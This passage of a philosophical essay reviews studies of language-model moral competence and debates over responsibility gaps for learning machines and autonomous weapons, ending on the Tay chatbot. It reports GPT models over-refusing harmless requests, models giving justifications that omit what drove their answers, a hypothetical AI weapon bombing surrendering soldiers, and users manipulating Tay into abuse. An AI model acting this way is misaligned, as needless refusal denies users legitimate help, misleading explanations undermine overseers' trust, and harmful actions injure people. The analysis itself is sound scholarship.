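A score of 48% is hard to judge without knowing how people would do. *MoReBench* gives a rough comparison. To check the rubrics, the researchers had experts write deliberately good reasoning about 30 of the cases, and this averaged only 0.53 to 0.55 out of 1.

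Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the comparison was unfair. The philosophers had written lists of everything that matters in a case, while the models had written open-ended answers, and a good answer rarely mentions everything. So Zhu and Lazar had models write lists too. On 100 of the cases, the lists by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 included 83.6%, 88.0% and 89.0% of the philosophers' points. The same models had scored about 70% with open-ended answers. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria broke the test's rule that a criterion should fit most good answers. When they had those criteria rewritten, the average score for open-ended answers rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

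This is convincing evidence that the low scores were partly an artefact of the test, but weaker evidence that the models reason well. Llama 3.2 3B, a model small enough to run on a phone, captured 81.2% of the philosophers' points, although its open-ended answers scored only 54.4. Since such a small model came within eight points of the best, the exercise is probably measuring how widely known these considerations are. Language models also did the rewriting, and they may have favoured wording that other models can easily satisfy. Zhu and Lazar say that their results do not settle whether models make their judgments for the right sort of reasons.

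They took 100 cases where the philosophers seemed to have the most to add and counted the points that only the philosophers or only the models had made. Across 11 models, the models made 5,748 such points and the philosophers made 2,542, but most of that lead came from points about how to frame the problem and reason about it. On consequences, harm and benefit, the two sides were nearly level, with 917 such points from the philosophers and 878 from the models. The philosophers more often mentioned effects on careers, institutions and relationships. So the models can identify a great deal of what can follow from an action, roughly as much as the experts put into their lists.

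Newer models also seem to cope better with irrelevant detail. *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, a Cosmos Institute essay by Seth Lazar, who co-authored several of these studies, describes a larger follow-up to the 2025 experiment. The team generated 1,000 cases and added noise, such as unrelated facts or a surrounding chat transcript. The models identified much the same relevant features with the noise as without it. The noise completely disrupted a very small model's answers, so the test can detect failure. However, it mainly compares each model's answers under the two conditions, so it would not reveal a relevant feature that a model missed in both.

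Other researchers, whom Zhu and Lazar cite, found that incidental emotional context could shift models' moral judgments by more than 30%. This is compatible with what Lazar's team found, because they measured which facts a model lists, and a model can list the same facts twice but reach different conclusions.

### Changing the details of one case

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, studied what models conclude. They placed nine models in three imaginary jobs, each ending in one decision. In one job, the model works in technical support for a smart-home company, which has told it to flag customers whose plan does not suit their needs. A confused elderly customer might benefit from a bigger plan but has already turned one down because of the cost, and the model has to decide whether to recommend the upgrade. Libert and colleagues look at how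 the choice changes when they alter the case, and do not count either choice as wrong in itself.

| Change to the case | Competent answer | Merely fluent answer |
|---|---|---|
| Same facts, different words | Stays the same | May flip, with an equally polished justification |
| Price rises from a trivial fee to half the customer's monthly pension | Turns against the sale, unless it was against it already | May ignore the price or change erratically |
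| The person who looks after the customer asks for the upgrade | Recommends it | May still refuse, citing the customer's vulnerability |

A fluent answer can sound as good as a competent one. A model might recommend a home upgrade because the customer deserves a home that is safe and easy to use, then advise against it when someone rewords the instructions, because the customer is short of money. Each reply is reasonable by itself, but together they suggest that neither reason determined the model's advice.

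Libert and colleagues ran each combination of five wordings and five levels of severity 100 times. Most models recommended the upgrade less often as the price rose, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose rate fell from 96% to 2%. GPT-5.4's rate also fell at first, but rose again when the price reached half the pension. Across all three jobs, such reversals were uncommon. In 22 of the 27 combinations of model and job, the rate either moved fairly steadily in one direction as the stakes rose or hardly moved at all.

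The same models were much worse at ignoring irrelevant changes in wording. For eight of the nine, how often they took the action differed by more than 50 percentage points between wordings in at least one job. The largest gap for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had responded clearly to the price, was 99 points, meaning it almost always took the action under one wording and almost never under another. The model also sometimes missed relevant changes. In a job at a financial company, it kept giving a customer details of the data policy after the legal team had warned that its documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online.

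From this, Libert and colleagues conclude that AI agents based on language models are "not currently the kind of object to which alignment can meaningfully apply". Alignment is the effort to make AI systems follow human values or intentions. Three scenarios are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. The 99-point gap is also the largest of many, and the researchers did not test humans, whose judgments also shift with wording. Still, the typical gap was large enough to matter. Few employers would keep a salesperson whose decision to sell to vulnerable customers depended on how the manual phrased its instructions.

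In another respect, the test is too easy. Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large recommended the upgrade about equally often whatever it cost, and this counts as acceptable under the scoring because the rate did not go up and down as the cost changed. In another task, about a chemical leak, several models scored almost perfectly by doing what the on-site engineer asked, however bad the leak was. A short list of rules with a few exceptions could score as well. Libert and colleagues admit that training models to score highly might push them towards rigid rules. The test is therefore more useful for showing that a model lacks moral competence than for proving that it has it.

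Lazar reports a similar gap between models' ability to rank statements and the choices they make. His team wrote sets of seven statements in which one important feature grew step by step. The models put the seven in the right order about 97% of the time. But when they had to choose between each statement and an unrelated one, their preference did not always strengthen as the feature grew. The best models scored 70% to 80% for coherence, compared with 10% for a model that had not been trained as an assistant.

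The same lab also tested whether models can tell when a rule deserves obedience. Researchers asked the models for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, in cases where helping would harm nobody. OpenAI's GPT models refused these requests nearly as often as requests they should have refused. Grok mostly helped with both kinds, while Claude and Gemini were better at telling them apart. The GPT models' answers resemble those of the men in Blair's study, who treated even conventional rules as binding, perhaps to look reformed. Lazar blames the models' refusals on training that makes them defer to authority. We therefore can't tell much from either set of answers about what the men or the models could understand.

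### Whether the stated reasons do any work

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, studied how language models justify their answers to moral dilemmas. They gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including whether to steal a drug for a dying wife, and collected more than 600 responses. Other language models graded the reasoning on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from fear of punishment, through respect for law and social order, to universal principles. The graders placed 86% of the responses in the top two stages, compared with only about a fifth of human adults. Kasat and colleagues suspect "moral ventriloquism", in which models have learned the language of mature moral reasoning without learning to reason that way.

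Their strongest evidence would be models whose choices don't match their justifications. Some models showed this mismatch, most of all GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, which gave high-minded reasons for choices that seemed to belong to a lower stage. Across all 13 models, though, higher-stage reasons tended to accompany higher-stage choices, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even the mismatches are hard to interpret, because Kohlberg graded people on their reasons, not their choices, and a person can argue from universal principles either for or against stealing the drug.

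The high stages are weak evidence either way. Developers train models to talk about rights and principles, and Kohlberg defined his top stages by that kind of talk, so the scores may only reflect this overlap, as Kasat and colleagues acknowledge. They also find it suspicious that each model stayed at about the same stage in every dilemma, but a person with firm principles would do that too. More worrying are the earlier experiments they cite, in which models wrote fluent explanations that left out what had determined their answers.

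Any of these tests could still fail to distinguish knowing what is right from doing it. Lazar calls the ability to recognise and understand reasons "analytical" competence and the disposition to act on them "practical" competence, and says that his lab has mostly studied the analytical kind. He suspects that nothing fundamental prevents models from acquiring practical competence too, but concedes that much work remains. The psychopathic surgeon in the previous section has plenty of analytical competence, but her patients need to know whether she will do the safety check when nobody is looking.

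Much of the disagreement among researchers comes from whether they ask models to list considerations or to decide. Studies find that models list considerations about as well as experts do, but that their decisions often depend on the wrong things. The dates of the studies also matter, because models have improved quickly. Kilov and colleagues tested models that are now well out of date, and even the models in the September 2026 study have successors. Researchers also have no agreed definition of moral competence. *Language Model Moral Competence*, a research overview from MINT Lab, to which Lazar belongs, points out that each new test defines the term in its own way and so reaches its own conclusion.

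Step 2 is therefore too sweeping. The better models have a good deal of moral understanding if that means knowing which considerations count and being able to explain why. If it also means reliably acting on those considerations, none of the nine models that Libert and colleagues tested had it consistently, although most did respond to rising stakes.

### Would a perfect score be enough?

Even if a future model passed every test, ignoring irrelevant details and responding to relevant ones, many philosophers would still deny that it was a moral agent, meaning something that can act morally or immorally in its own right. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes a strong sense of moral competence that also requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and says that current models lack it. Testing a model's answers can't directly measure whether it is concerned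 for others.

Kenneth Himma argued in 2009 that a moral agent must be conscious, partly because punishing something makes sense only if it can find the punishment unpleasant. This is a good reason not to punish a machine that feels nothing, but a weaker reason to think that such a machine could not act with care. Acting with care depends on how the machine treats people, whether or not they can punish it afterwards.

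In 2021, Carissa Véliz compared algorithms to the zombies of philosophical thought experiments, which behave exactly like people but experience nothing. She argues that one has to know what pain is like to understand what it means to hurt someone, and that for a system that has never felt anything, values are just items on a list with numbers attached. The rapist Levy quotes, who had not found fear unpleasant himself, gives her argument some support.

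The best reply to Véliz is that people often understand harms they have never suffered. A doctor who has never had a kidney stone knows why a patient needs relief, and someone born unable to feel physical pain can see that torture is wrong. Véliz could answer that both have at least felt something bad, such as grief or disappointment, and can use that to understand other harms. Human examples can't settle whether a being that had never felt anything could do the same. If she is right, though, even our imaginary perfect score would not be evidence of moral understanding, because a zombie would get it too. That is awkward, since we can judge each other's understanding only by what people say and do.

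Aristotle thought that acting well also takes practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation calls for. People acquire it through experience and good habits, and no set of rules can replace it. Some philosophers doubt that a machine could ever have it. This was a strong objection to older proposals to program a moral theory into a computer, but language models learn from many cases rather than from a moral theory, and the better ones now seem good at picking out what matters in a written story. Doing so in real life is harder because, as Lazar points out, whoever reduces a real situation to a few hundred words has already picked out most of what matters. His lab has therefore begun to test models on video. Aristotle also thought that a wise person must want the right things, and a model might be fully able to see what a situation calls for without anyone knowing whether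 it meets that requirement.

In 2004, Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders defined moral agency without requiring a mind. In their view, a moral agent is anything that interacts with its surroundings, can act without being prompted, can adapt its own rules to experience, and can do good or harm. They called this "mindless morality" and accepted that it included rescue dogs. If a machine does harm, people can correct, disconnect or delete it without supposing that it deserves blame.

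The obvious objection is that this changes the subject from responsibility to handling. Correcting, disconnecting and deleting are ways of handling a thing, and Strawson contrasted handling people with holding them responsible. Floridi and Sanders can reply that this is an advantage, because a hospital has to decide today whether its software treats patients with enough care and can't wait for a theory of consciousness. Their account works well for acting responsibly if that requires only careful conduct. It is much less useful for deciding whether the machine could deserve blame, which is Himma and Véliz's concern.

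*Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) sets a higher bar, but it also doesn't require consciousness. For List, a system has free will if it acts on goals and beliefs, has more than one course of action open to it, and controls what it does, meaning that its goals and beliefs make the difference to its action. We test for this by asking whether the best explanation of the system's behaviour treats it as an agent that makes choices, as we treat someone who plans a crime but not a sleepwalker. A system can pass this test even if it runs on fixed rules or its behaviour can be predicted. If List is right, Porter and colleagues are too quick to say that a machine cannot choose to act otherwise.

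Critics might object that explaining a machine as if it made choices does not mean that it makes any. List replies that humans, too, consist of mindless parts, and that we credit them with choice because their behaviour can hardly be explained without it. A machine could in principle meet this standard, but it is a demanding one. When a change of wording moves a model's decision by 99 points, it is doubtful that the model's goals and beliefs made the difference. Free will is also at most a precondition for moral responsibility. The con man who robbed elderly women had as much free will as anyone, yet philosophers still disagree about whether he was to blame.

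Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argued in 2019 that even a robot with all the right abilities would not be morally responsible, because engineers gave it those abilities. Suppose a surgeon secretly implanted a new set of values in someone overnight. Most people would hesitate to blame that person for acting on them the next morning, and would blame the surgeon instead. On this view, a robot is always in the same position as that person.

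But nobody chooses their own upbringing either, and JoJo's father shaped him about as deliberately as any engineer could. Hakli and Mäkelä can answer that most children gradually get the chance to question what their parents taught them. By that standard, a system that kept revising its own rules for years after release should have a stronger case, since it would be shaped less by its makers' choices and more by its own experience. Hakli and Mäkelä could still exclude it because engineers built its ability to learn, but it is hard to see why the origin of that ability should matter more for a machine than for a child.

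## A lift that keeps learning: the 2004 argument that nobody is responsible

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias describes an office lift that keeps revising its own rules as people use it. An executive waits half an hour for it on the 34th floor and misses a business meeting, at considerable financial cost. Nobody would blame the lift, and Matthias argues that we could not fairly blame anyone else either. The manufacturer replies that the lift changed its own parameters to suit the building's traffic, so no engineer could have predicted or prevented this wait. Matthias accepts the excuse. If he is right, steps 4 to 6 of the argument about machines hold for the lift, and nobody answers for the executive's loss.

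### From the operating manual to the learning machine

Matthias begins with machines that do not learn. Their manufacturers supply an operating manual that describes what the machine will do in normal use, so the operator can decide how to use it. In his view, the manufacturer thereby transfers control to the operator, and responsibility with it. If someone gets hurt, the operator is responsible if the machine worked as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it did not. He thinks even a candle has a manual, though an unwritten one. Someone who burns down the house with an ordinary candle is to blame, but the manufacturer is to blame if the candle explodes.

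Sometimes nobody is to blame for an accident, so society bears the cost. Matthias gives the example of a NASA technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars. Signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm blocks the view, and the vehicle falls into a hole.

Now suppose the vehicle steers itself. It stores a picture of each stretch of ground it crosses and an estimate of how easy the crossing was, and it avoids ground that looks like the difficult stretches. It falls into a hole anyway. The operator gave no command, and the programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle collected the misleading pictures on Mars. No manual could have listed what the vehicle would do, so control never passed to the operator, and Matthias thinks the manufacturer no longer has it either.

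He describes how programmers gradually got into this position. A conventional programmer writes every instruction, can read them all, and is to blame for any mistake in them. With an expert system, which draws conclusions from a store of written rules, she no longer sets the order in which the computer applies the rules, but she can still read and correct each one. A neural network has weights instead of readable rules, so she has to infer what it has learned by testing it. If the network goes on learning in use, even her test results go out of date. In genetic programming, the computer generates many programs, recombines the most successful ones and repeats the process, producing a program that nobody wrote. Finally, a robot or program that moves around by itself may do harm out of its maker's sight, and the maker may hear of it too late to step in.

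Each of these methods reduces the maker's control, but none removes it entirely. Matthias acknowledges that the designer of a neural network still chooses its structure and decides what its inputs and outputs mean. The designer also chooses the score that the network learns to maximise and can limit what the machine may do. Matthias measures control by whether the maker can direct or check each thing the machine does, and by that measure the maker's control certainly shrinks.

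Matthias also argues that a machine that learns in use must make mistakes. He imagines a tower with 90 floors and 16 lifts, and a week-long conference on floor 34. The software has to discover that idle lifts should wait at that floor, and a week later that they no longer should. It can only do this by trying things, and some of them will turn out badly. Mathematicians may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the best possible value, but some waits along the way could still be very long. The maker therefore has to permit some errors. No human could supervise 16 lifts in real time, and Matthias thinks simpler machines could not do the job.

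He concludes that it would be unjust to hold people responsible for machines "over which they could not have sufficient control". Society therefore has to find another way to deal with the harm.

### Fifteen strandings a year

Some invented numbers make it easier to see what the manufacturer can and cannot foresee. Suppose the software makes 2,000 decisions a day about which lift to send to which call. In 1 per cent of them, or 20 a day, it tries an unproven option, and 1 in 500 of these trials strands someone for half an hour. The expected number of strandings is then:

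2,000 × 0.01 × 1/500 = 0.04 a day, or about 15 a year.

If the trials are independent, the chance of a stranding on any given day is about 4 per cent, so the manufacturer could truthfully say that it did not expect one on the day of the executive's meeting. But the chance of a whole year without one is less than one in two million, and about 95 years in 100 would have between 8 and 22. The manufacturer cannot foresee who will get stuck or when, but it can foresee this kind of harm and tell the building's owner to expect a stranding every three or four weeks.

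The manufacturer could also halve the strandings by halving the number of trials, but that would slow the learning. A simple cap on waiting time would work better. A fixed rule, which the learning cannot alter, could send the nearest available lift to any call that has gone unanswered for five minutes. The software would still make about 15 very bad choices a year, but each would leave a passenger waiting perhaps six or seven minutes. Nobody would have to predict which choices these were, because the rule depends only on how long a call has waited. Other passengers would wait a little longer while a lift made a detour, and the cap wouldn't help if a lift broke down or if there were more overdue calls than lifts.

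Such a rule, which Matthias does not discuss, weakens his argument considerably. He is right that a lift cannot learn by trial and error without making errors, but that does not mean it must be free to make errors of any size. It can learn just as much from a five-minute wait as from a thirty-minute one.

He considers the reply that makers can predict a learning machine's behaviour statistically, and rejects it in a footnote. Even if 97% of lifts operate within 1% of their optimal performance, he says, this is no guarantee against errors and therefore "not a useful answer to the responsibility question".

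He is right about that statistic. In the invented example, if each decision answers one call and the usual wait is 30 seconds, then 15 half-hour waits a year add less than 0.04 seconds to the average. The lift could easily be within 1% of its best possible performance and still make someone wait half an hour every few weeks. The average is of little use to the executive, who cares how often these long waits happen. The manufacturer can estimate that too, for instance by running the software in a simulated building.

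But people can be responsible for harm they weren't certain would happen. A hospital that leaves one nurse in charge of forty patients can't predict which patient will get the wrong drug, but it can expect that one will, and it is responsible for the staffing. The expected number of errors doesn't by itself settle whether either the hospital or the lift company is to blame, because a low number may be acceptable for a useful service. Knowing that number does let us ask whether it was reasonable to run the risk when it could so easily have been reduced.

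In another footnote, Matthias concedes that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts if its manual did not properly warn of the dangers. He calls this "a different point" and adds that there may have been no safe alternative to sell. But it seems to be the same point, because the executive already has someone to complain to if the manufacturer can answer for deciding to sell a lift that will strand people.

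### Sparrow's weapon

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow 2007) describes a case with far worse harm. An uncrewed aircraft directed by an AI system bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. There was no malfunction or confusion about the orders. The system had reasons for the bombing, such as the burden of guarding prisoners, but they do not justify it. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks whom we should put on trial instead.

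Sparrow considers the programmers first. If they were negligent, they are to blame. But if they warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the army accepted that risk. The more a machine learns from its own experience, the less its choices reflect what the programmers put into it. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

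The commanding officer seems a better candidate. An officer who orders long-range artillery to fire knows that some shells may land off target and answers for the people they kill. Sparrow accepts that this comparison may hold for a weapon that is merely unpredictable. He thinks it fails for a weapon that really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence but do not determine what it does.

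The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that we can hold something responsible only if we can punish it, and that punishment requires suffering. The machine would have to suffer in a way that moved us, so that if we punished it and later found it innocent, we would feel that we had wronged it. Switching it off would not be enough. He points out that an army would gain little from such machines, because it would have to care about their deaths as much as those of its human soldiers.

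Sparrow compares his weapon to a child soldier. Child soldiers decide enough for themselves that their commanders don't fully control them, but don't understand the moral significance of killing well enough to deserve punishment. He thinks intelligent weapons will be in the same position for the foreseeable future. He concludes that armies should not use them, because we owe it even to our enemies that someone can answer for their deaths.

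Matthias's argument depends on the machine being unpredictable, whereas Sparrow says that unpredictability alone leaves the officer responsible. By Sparrow's standard, the lift creates no responsibility gap, because its manufacturer is in the same position as the officer with the artillery. Sparrow's argument applies only to machines that make choices in a stronger sense, and he admits that he cannot say exactly what that sense is.

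Sparrow accepts that requiring a human to approve every attack would solve the problem for a while, but he expects the speed of combat to force humans out of that role. Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, would prohibit weapons that operate without human supervision but allow some that a person supervises and can stop.

Sparrow's conclusion also casts doubt on his premise. If it is wrong to send out a weapon when nobody can answer for its killings, then an officer who knowingly does so has done wrong and can be blamed for it. Sparrow could reply that massacring prisoners is a separate wrong from sending out a dangerous weapon, and that nobody has answered for the massacre. Much of the later debate is about whether this reply works.

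### Tracing the harm to an earlier decision

Suppose a man with epilepsy knows that he may have a seizure at any time but drives anyway, has a seizure and seriously injures a cyclist. He could not have steered away, but few people would excuse him, because he could have chosen not to drive. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) uses this example of tracing responsibility back to an earlier choice to argue that a lack of control does not remove responsibility. The commander who deploys an autonomous weapon and the owner who uses a self-driving car do not know when an accident will happen, but they know, or have a duty to find out, what kinds of accident can happen.

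The chapter draws from this the general principle that people who take a risk are responsible for it and may be punished if things go wrong. But everyone who drives knows they might kill someone, and we don't blame careful drivers who have bad luck. Suppose instead that the man had had no seizures for ten years, took his medicine and drove with his doctor's approval. He would owe the cyclist an explanation and might well feel terrible, but it is doubtful that he would deserve blame. Tracing leads to a decision that somebody can answer for, but whether that person is to blame depends on whether the decision was reasonable.

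Sparrow might object that nobody chose the seizure, whereas his weapon chose to bomb the soldiers, and that this choice comes between the officer's order and the deaths. But a choice by someone else does not always remove a person's responsibility. The borstal boys in the Dorset Yacht case chose to damage the yacht, and their guards could still owe its owners a duty of care. An officer who has good reason to expect that a weapon will sometimes bomb people who are surrendering is in much the same position. Sparrow's example of child soldiers supports this too, because, as the 2025 chapter points out, most people would blame the officer who gave a child a gun if the child killed civilians.

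### What a commander controls

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, explains how the officer can have control even though the weapon picks the target. He says a person controls an outcome if some order would bring it about and it would not happen without that order. Both conditions must hold in all relevantly similar situations, not just the actual one.

Suppose a commander sends a weapon to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and it bombs surrendering soldiers. She controlled whether a weapon that might bomb the wrong people was in the air, but not whether these soldiers died. If the weather or traffic had been a little different, the same order might have led the weapon to bomb someone else or nobody. Himmelreich calls the deaths of these soldiers a "particular outcome" and the broader state of affairs, in which the weapon bombs some targets or none, a "probabilistic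 outcome".

To show that control over a probabilistic outcome can be enough for responsibility, he imagines a killer who switches on a machine that will kill one of two victims at random. The killer cannot control which victim dies, but it would be absurd to excuse him for that reason. Similarly, the lift manufacturer cannot control whether this executive gets stuck on this day, but it does control whether the people in the building run a risk of about 15 strandings a year. Matthias overlooks this difference in his footnote about statistics.

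The killer is too easy a case, since he wants a death and is certain to get one. Himmelreich therefore adds the case of a mountain rescue leader who sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing the attempt is dangerous. The climber and one ranger die. The leader has to explain the decision, and perhaps apologise, but may have done nothing wrong. Himmelreich claims only that the commander is likewise answerable for the risk she took. Whether she is also to blame depends on what she knew and on the duties of her role.

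This is narrower than what armies and courts mean by command responsibility. Roughly, that legal doctrine makes commanders liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. It fits machines badly, because a machine does not commit crimes in the legal sense and there is no point in punishing it. Himmelreich doesn't need the doctrine, because the commander in his account answers for her own order.

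A relative of one of the dead soldiers might find this unsatisfying, because the commander answers only for taking a risk, and the relative wants someone to answer for the bombing. The way people ordinarily assign blame seems to support the relative. A drunk driver who kills a child did not choose the child or the moment, but her parents blame him for her death and not just for driving drunk.

A drunk driver who kills a child did not choose the child or the moment, but her parents blame him for her death, not just for driving drunk.

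### Carelessness, bad luck and surprise

Negligence includes a test of reasonableness, which tracing lacks. If the lift company left out the cap, it failed to take a simple precaution against a harm it could easily have estimated. The executive can fairly blame it, although nobody there could have predicted his wait. If the company fitted the cap and gave proper warnings, and he then missed his meeting because he waited seven minutes, nobody is to blame, but that doesn't seem to leave a gap in responsibility. A short wait for a well-designed lift doesn't call for blame any more than the loss of the Mars vehicle in the sandstorm, which Matthias himself accepted as bad luck.

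The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller extend this reasoning to more serious harm. We accept that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone involved took all reasonable precautions, and they say we should accept the same of AI if the risk is as low as technology allows and nobody bears an unfair share of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, object that this assumes we know what counts as reasonable care with AI, which is what we most need to find out. Engineers have settled that question for bridges, but nobody has for AI. If technical experts set the standard, they may honestly conclude that they did all they should have, while the public disagrees. Courts faced a similar problem with medical negligence and have become less willing to rely only on what doctors consider acceptable.

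This is a good reason not to let the industry set the standard, but it doesn't show that there is no standard. Some cases are easy to judge. For example, a court could find, without any theory of AI, that half an hour is too long to wait for a lift.

It is harder to say who is responsible when even the kind of harm was not foreseeable. Suppose the lift learns that leaving its doors open on the 34th floor shortens waiting times, and one night this lets smoke from a fire spread to other floors. A fire engineer might have thought of this risk and a lift engineer might have missed it, so whether the company should have known depends on whether it should have asked a fire engineer. If no expert could reasonably have thought of it, nobody is to blame, and according to the 2025 chapter there may then be a gap in responsibility.

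Himmelreich is less worried, because he thinks anyone can foresee that mistakes might happen. But that is true of almost everything people do, and if it were enough for blame, we would be to blame for every accident that followed from our actions. To be blamed, people must have been able to expect something more specific, such as long waits or attacks on the wrong soldiers. How specific is a matter of judgment, and companies have an interest in describing the harm so precisely that nobody could have foreseen it. But they can use this excuse only once, because after the first fire every lift manufacturer knows about the doors.

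### Denying the gap, or filling it by choice

Some philosophers think there was never a responsibility gap. Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer distinguish two sorts of argument for one. The first appeals to the unusual ways in which technology involves people in causing harm, and the second to how little people can know about what will happen. The three philosophers reply that our everyday ideas about responsibility can cope with both. The lift example supports their reply, since we needed only the familiar ideas of risk and carelessness to deal with it.

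Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that our practices of holding people responsible are flexible enough to include machines. We could hold an AI system to account by imposing sanctions on it and correcting its behaviour, much as we do with people to improve their future conduct. This seems less convincing, because although retraining the lift might well prevent another long wait, it would be odd for the executive to resent the lift or demand an apology from it. Correcting it is what Strawson called managing or handling, and Matthias never denied that we can repair machines.

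Kiener (2025) denies the gap in a different way, arguing that numerous people are responsible for the harm that AI causes, and calls this "responsibility abundance". The 1987 sinking of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which killed nearly 200 people, shows how this can happen. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* describes a crew member who was asleep and left the doors open, someone else who failed to check them, and designers who had not fitted a warning light. It was hard to work out each person's share of the blame, but that doesn't mean nobody was to blame. With AI, too, the problem may often be that everyone involved can blame someone else.

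Others accept that there may be gaps in responsibility but suggest that people could volunteer to fill them. Champagne and Tonkens, replying to Sparrow in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that someone of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever a military robot does. A general who had accepted it might think harder before using the robot, and victims' families would know who was answerable for its actions.

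However, agreeing to take the blame does not make a person blameworthy. If I offer to serve your prison sentence, you are still the one who committed the crime. A general who had no influence over the weapon and simply agreed to be punished for it would be a scapegoat. Kiener had made a more modest proposal in 2022, that people should make themselves answerable, which means they owe the victims an explanation and perhaps an apology. They can do this even after the harm has happened. This is much easier to accept. Parents apologise for a window their child has broken without pretending that they threw the ball. But the proposal depends on someone being willing, and a company that expects a lawsuit may not be.

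### Four gaps

Philosophers sometimes mean different things by "the responsibility gap". *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the concept defective and proposes dividing it in two. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci divide it into four and point out that Matthias was concerned with only one, the gap in culpability. They add that this gap existed before learning machines, since large bureaucracies and companies have long caused harm for which it was hard to blame anyone in particular.

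The culpability gap is fairly small. When the kind of harm was foreseeable, somebody can usually answer for the decision to risk it, and that person is to blame if the risk was unreasonable. The gap remains where reasonable people could not have imagined the kind of harm that occurred. It may also remain where many people each made a tiny mistake and the total harm is out of proportion to what any of them deserves. The 2025 chapter argues that even this would probably not be a moral disaster, because engineers can prevent a repetition without punishing anyone, and we can honour the dead in other ways, such as a funeral. That is true, but engineers are more likely to fix a machine if somebody can hold them accountable for doing so.

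Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call the next gap a gap in "moral accountability", meaning people's ability to explain to each other what they did and why. A doctor who relies on an opaque program may be unable to tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis. The replies to Matthias do little about this, because they identify who owes an explanation but don't supply one. The lift company can explain why it let the software experiment and why it chose a cap of five minutes, which is probably enough for an executive who arrived late. A patient who had an operation for a cancer they never had will want to know why the program reported one. Making AI systems easier to interpret would help, but even if experts can explain an error months later, it doesn't follow that anyone could have foreseen it.

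A gap in public accountability arises when citizens cannot get the authorities to explain their decisions. When officials decided cases themselves, citizens could ask them why. As software takes over, more of the real choices fall to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private companies that the public cannot question. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's accounts of contractors for some US states who could not or would not say why their systems had misallocated welfare benefits. None of the philosophical replies closes this gap, and it would exist even if the software never learned. Governments could narrow it considerably by refusing to buy systems whose makers will not explain them.

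The last gap is in active responsibility, which is close to what it means to act responsibly. People who build or use AI may not realise that preventing harm is part of their job, or they may lack the training or motivation to do it. Tracing and negligence make this gap more serious because they depend so heavily on decisions people make before anything goes wrong. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want organisations to ensure that, for anything important the system does, at least one person understands the system's limits and knows that they may have to answer for what it does. At the lift company, that could be an engineer whose job includes asking how long a passenger might have to wait.

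## Tay and Grok: two chatbots that turned abusive

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that wrote like a young American woman, answered people who addressed it on Twitter, and learned from the public. Within a day it was denying the Holocaust, and Microsoft withdrew it. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the same site (now called X), praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Tay had picked up abuse from its users, whereas Grok changed because people at xAI had changed the software around it.

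### Tay's sixteen hours

Microsoft built Tay to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. On the day of its release, Fortune (2016) reported that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it. The Future of Life Institute (2016) explained that Tay learned by analysing the tweets people sent it and incorporating their language. Some people sent it abuse, and Tay soon called the Holocaust "made up", recommended concentration camps for black people and insulted a woman by name. Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours, according to WBUR (2023).

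Not all of this involved learning. The technology publisher O'Reilly recounts that users encouraged Tay to repeat variations on "Hitler was right", and a program can repeat a slogan without changing. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, Tay began by parroting people and went on to generate abusive posts of its own. Only those later posts could be evidence of learning, and Microsoft's public explanation does not separate them from the parroted ones. Tay may be a less clear case of a system learning while in use than its reputation suggests.

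That explanation is Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), by Peter Lee, who ran the company's research division. Lee wrote that Microsoft had built in a lot of filters, studied how diverse groups of users got on with Tay, and stress-tested it "specifically to make interacting with Tay a positive experience". According to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*, Microsoft had also written replies in advance for some sensitive subjects, such as the death of Eric Garner, a black man whom police had put in a chokehold. So the company knew that Tay might say something offensive about race. Lee said the company had prepared for many types of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack", in which a group of users exploited a vulnerability that he did not identify.

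Microsoft also had experience with XiaoIce, its chatbot in China, which had about 40 million users. Lee wrote that this success led the company to wonder whether such an AI would be "just as captivating" in a radically different culture. XiaoIce was good evidence that people enjoy talking to a chatbot, but poor evidence of what hostile strangers on Twitter would do to one. Because Microsoft thought the two settings were so different, it had a reason to be wary of relying on its experience in China.

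Studies with willing volunteers can easily miss this kind of trouble. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in 1,000 would try to make Tay say something vile. In a study of 200 people, the chance that nobody tries is 0.999 to the power of 200, or about 82%, so the study would probably not reveal the problem. If 100,000 people then talk to Tay on Twitter, about 100 of them will try, and they can swap tips. Microsoft could not have known who they would be or which trick would work, but it could have foreseen that people would try and roughly what kind of harm would result.

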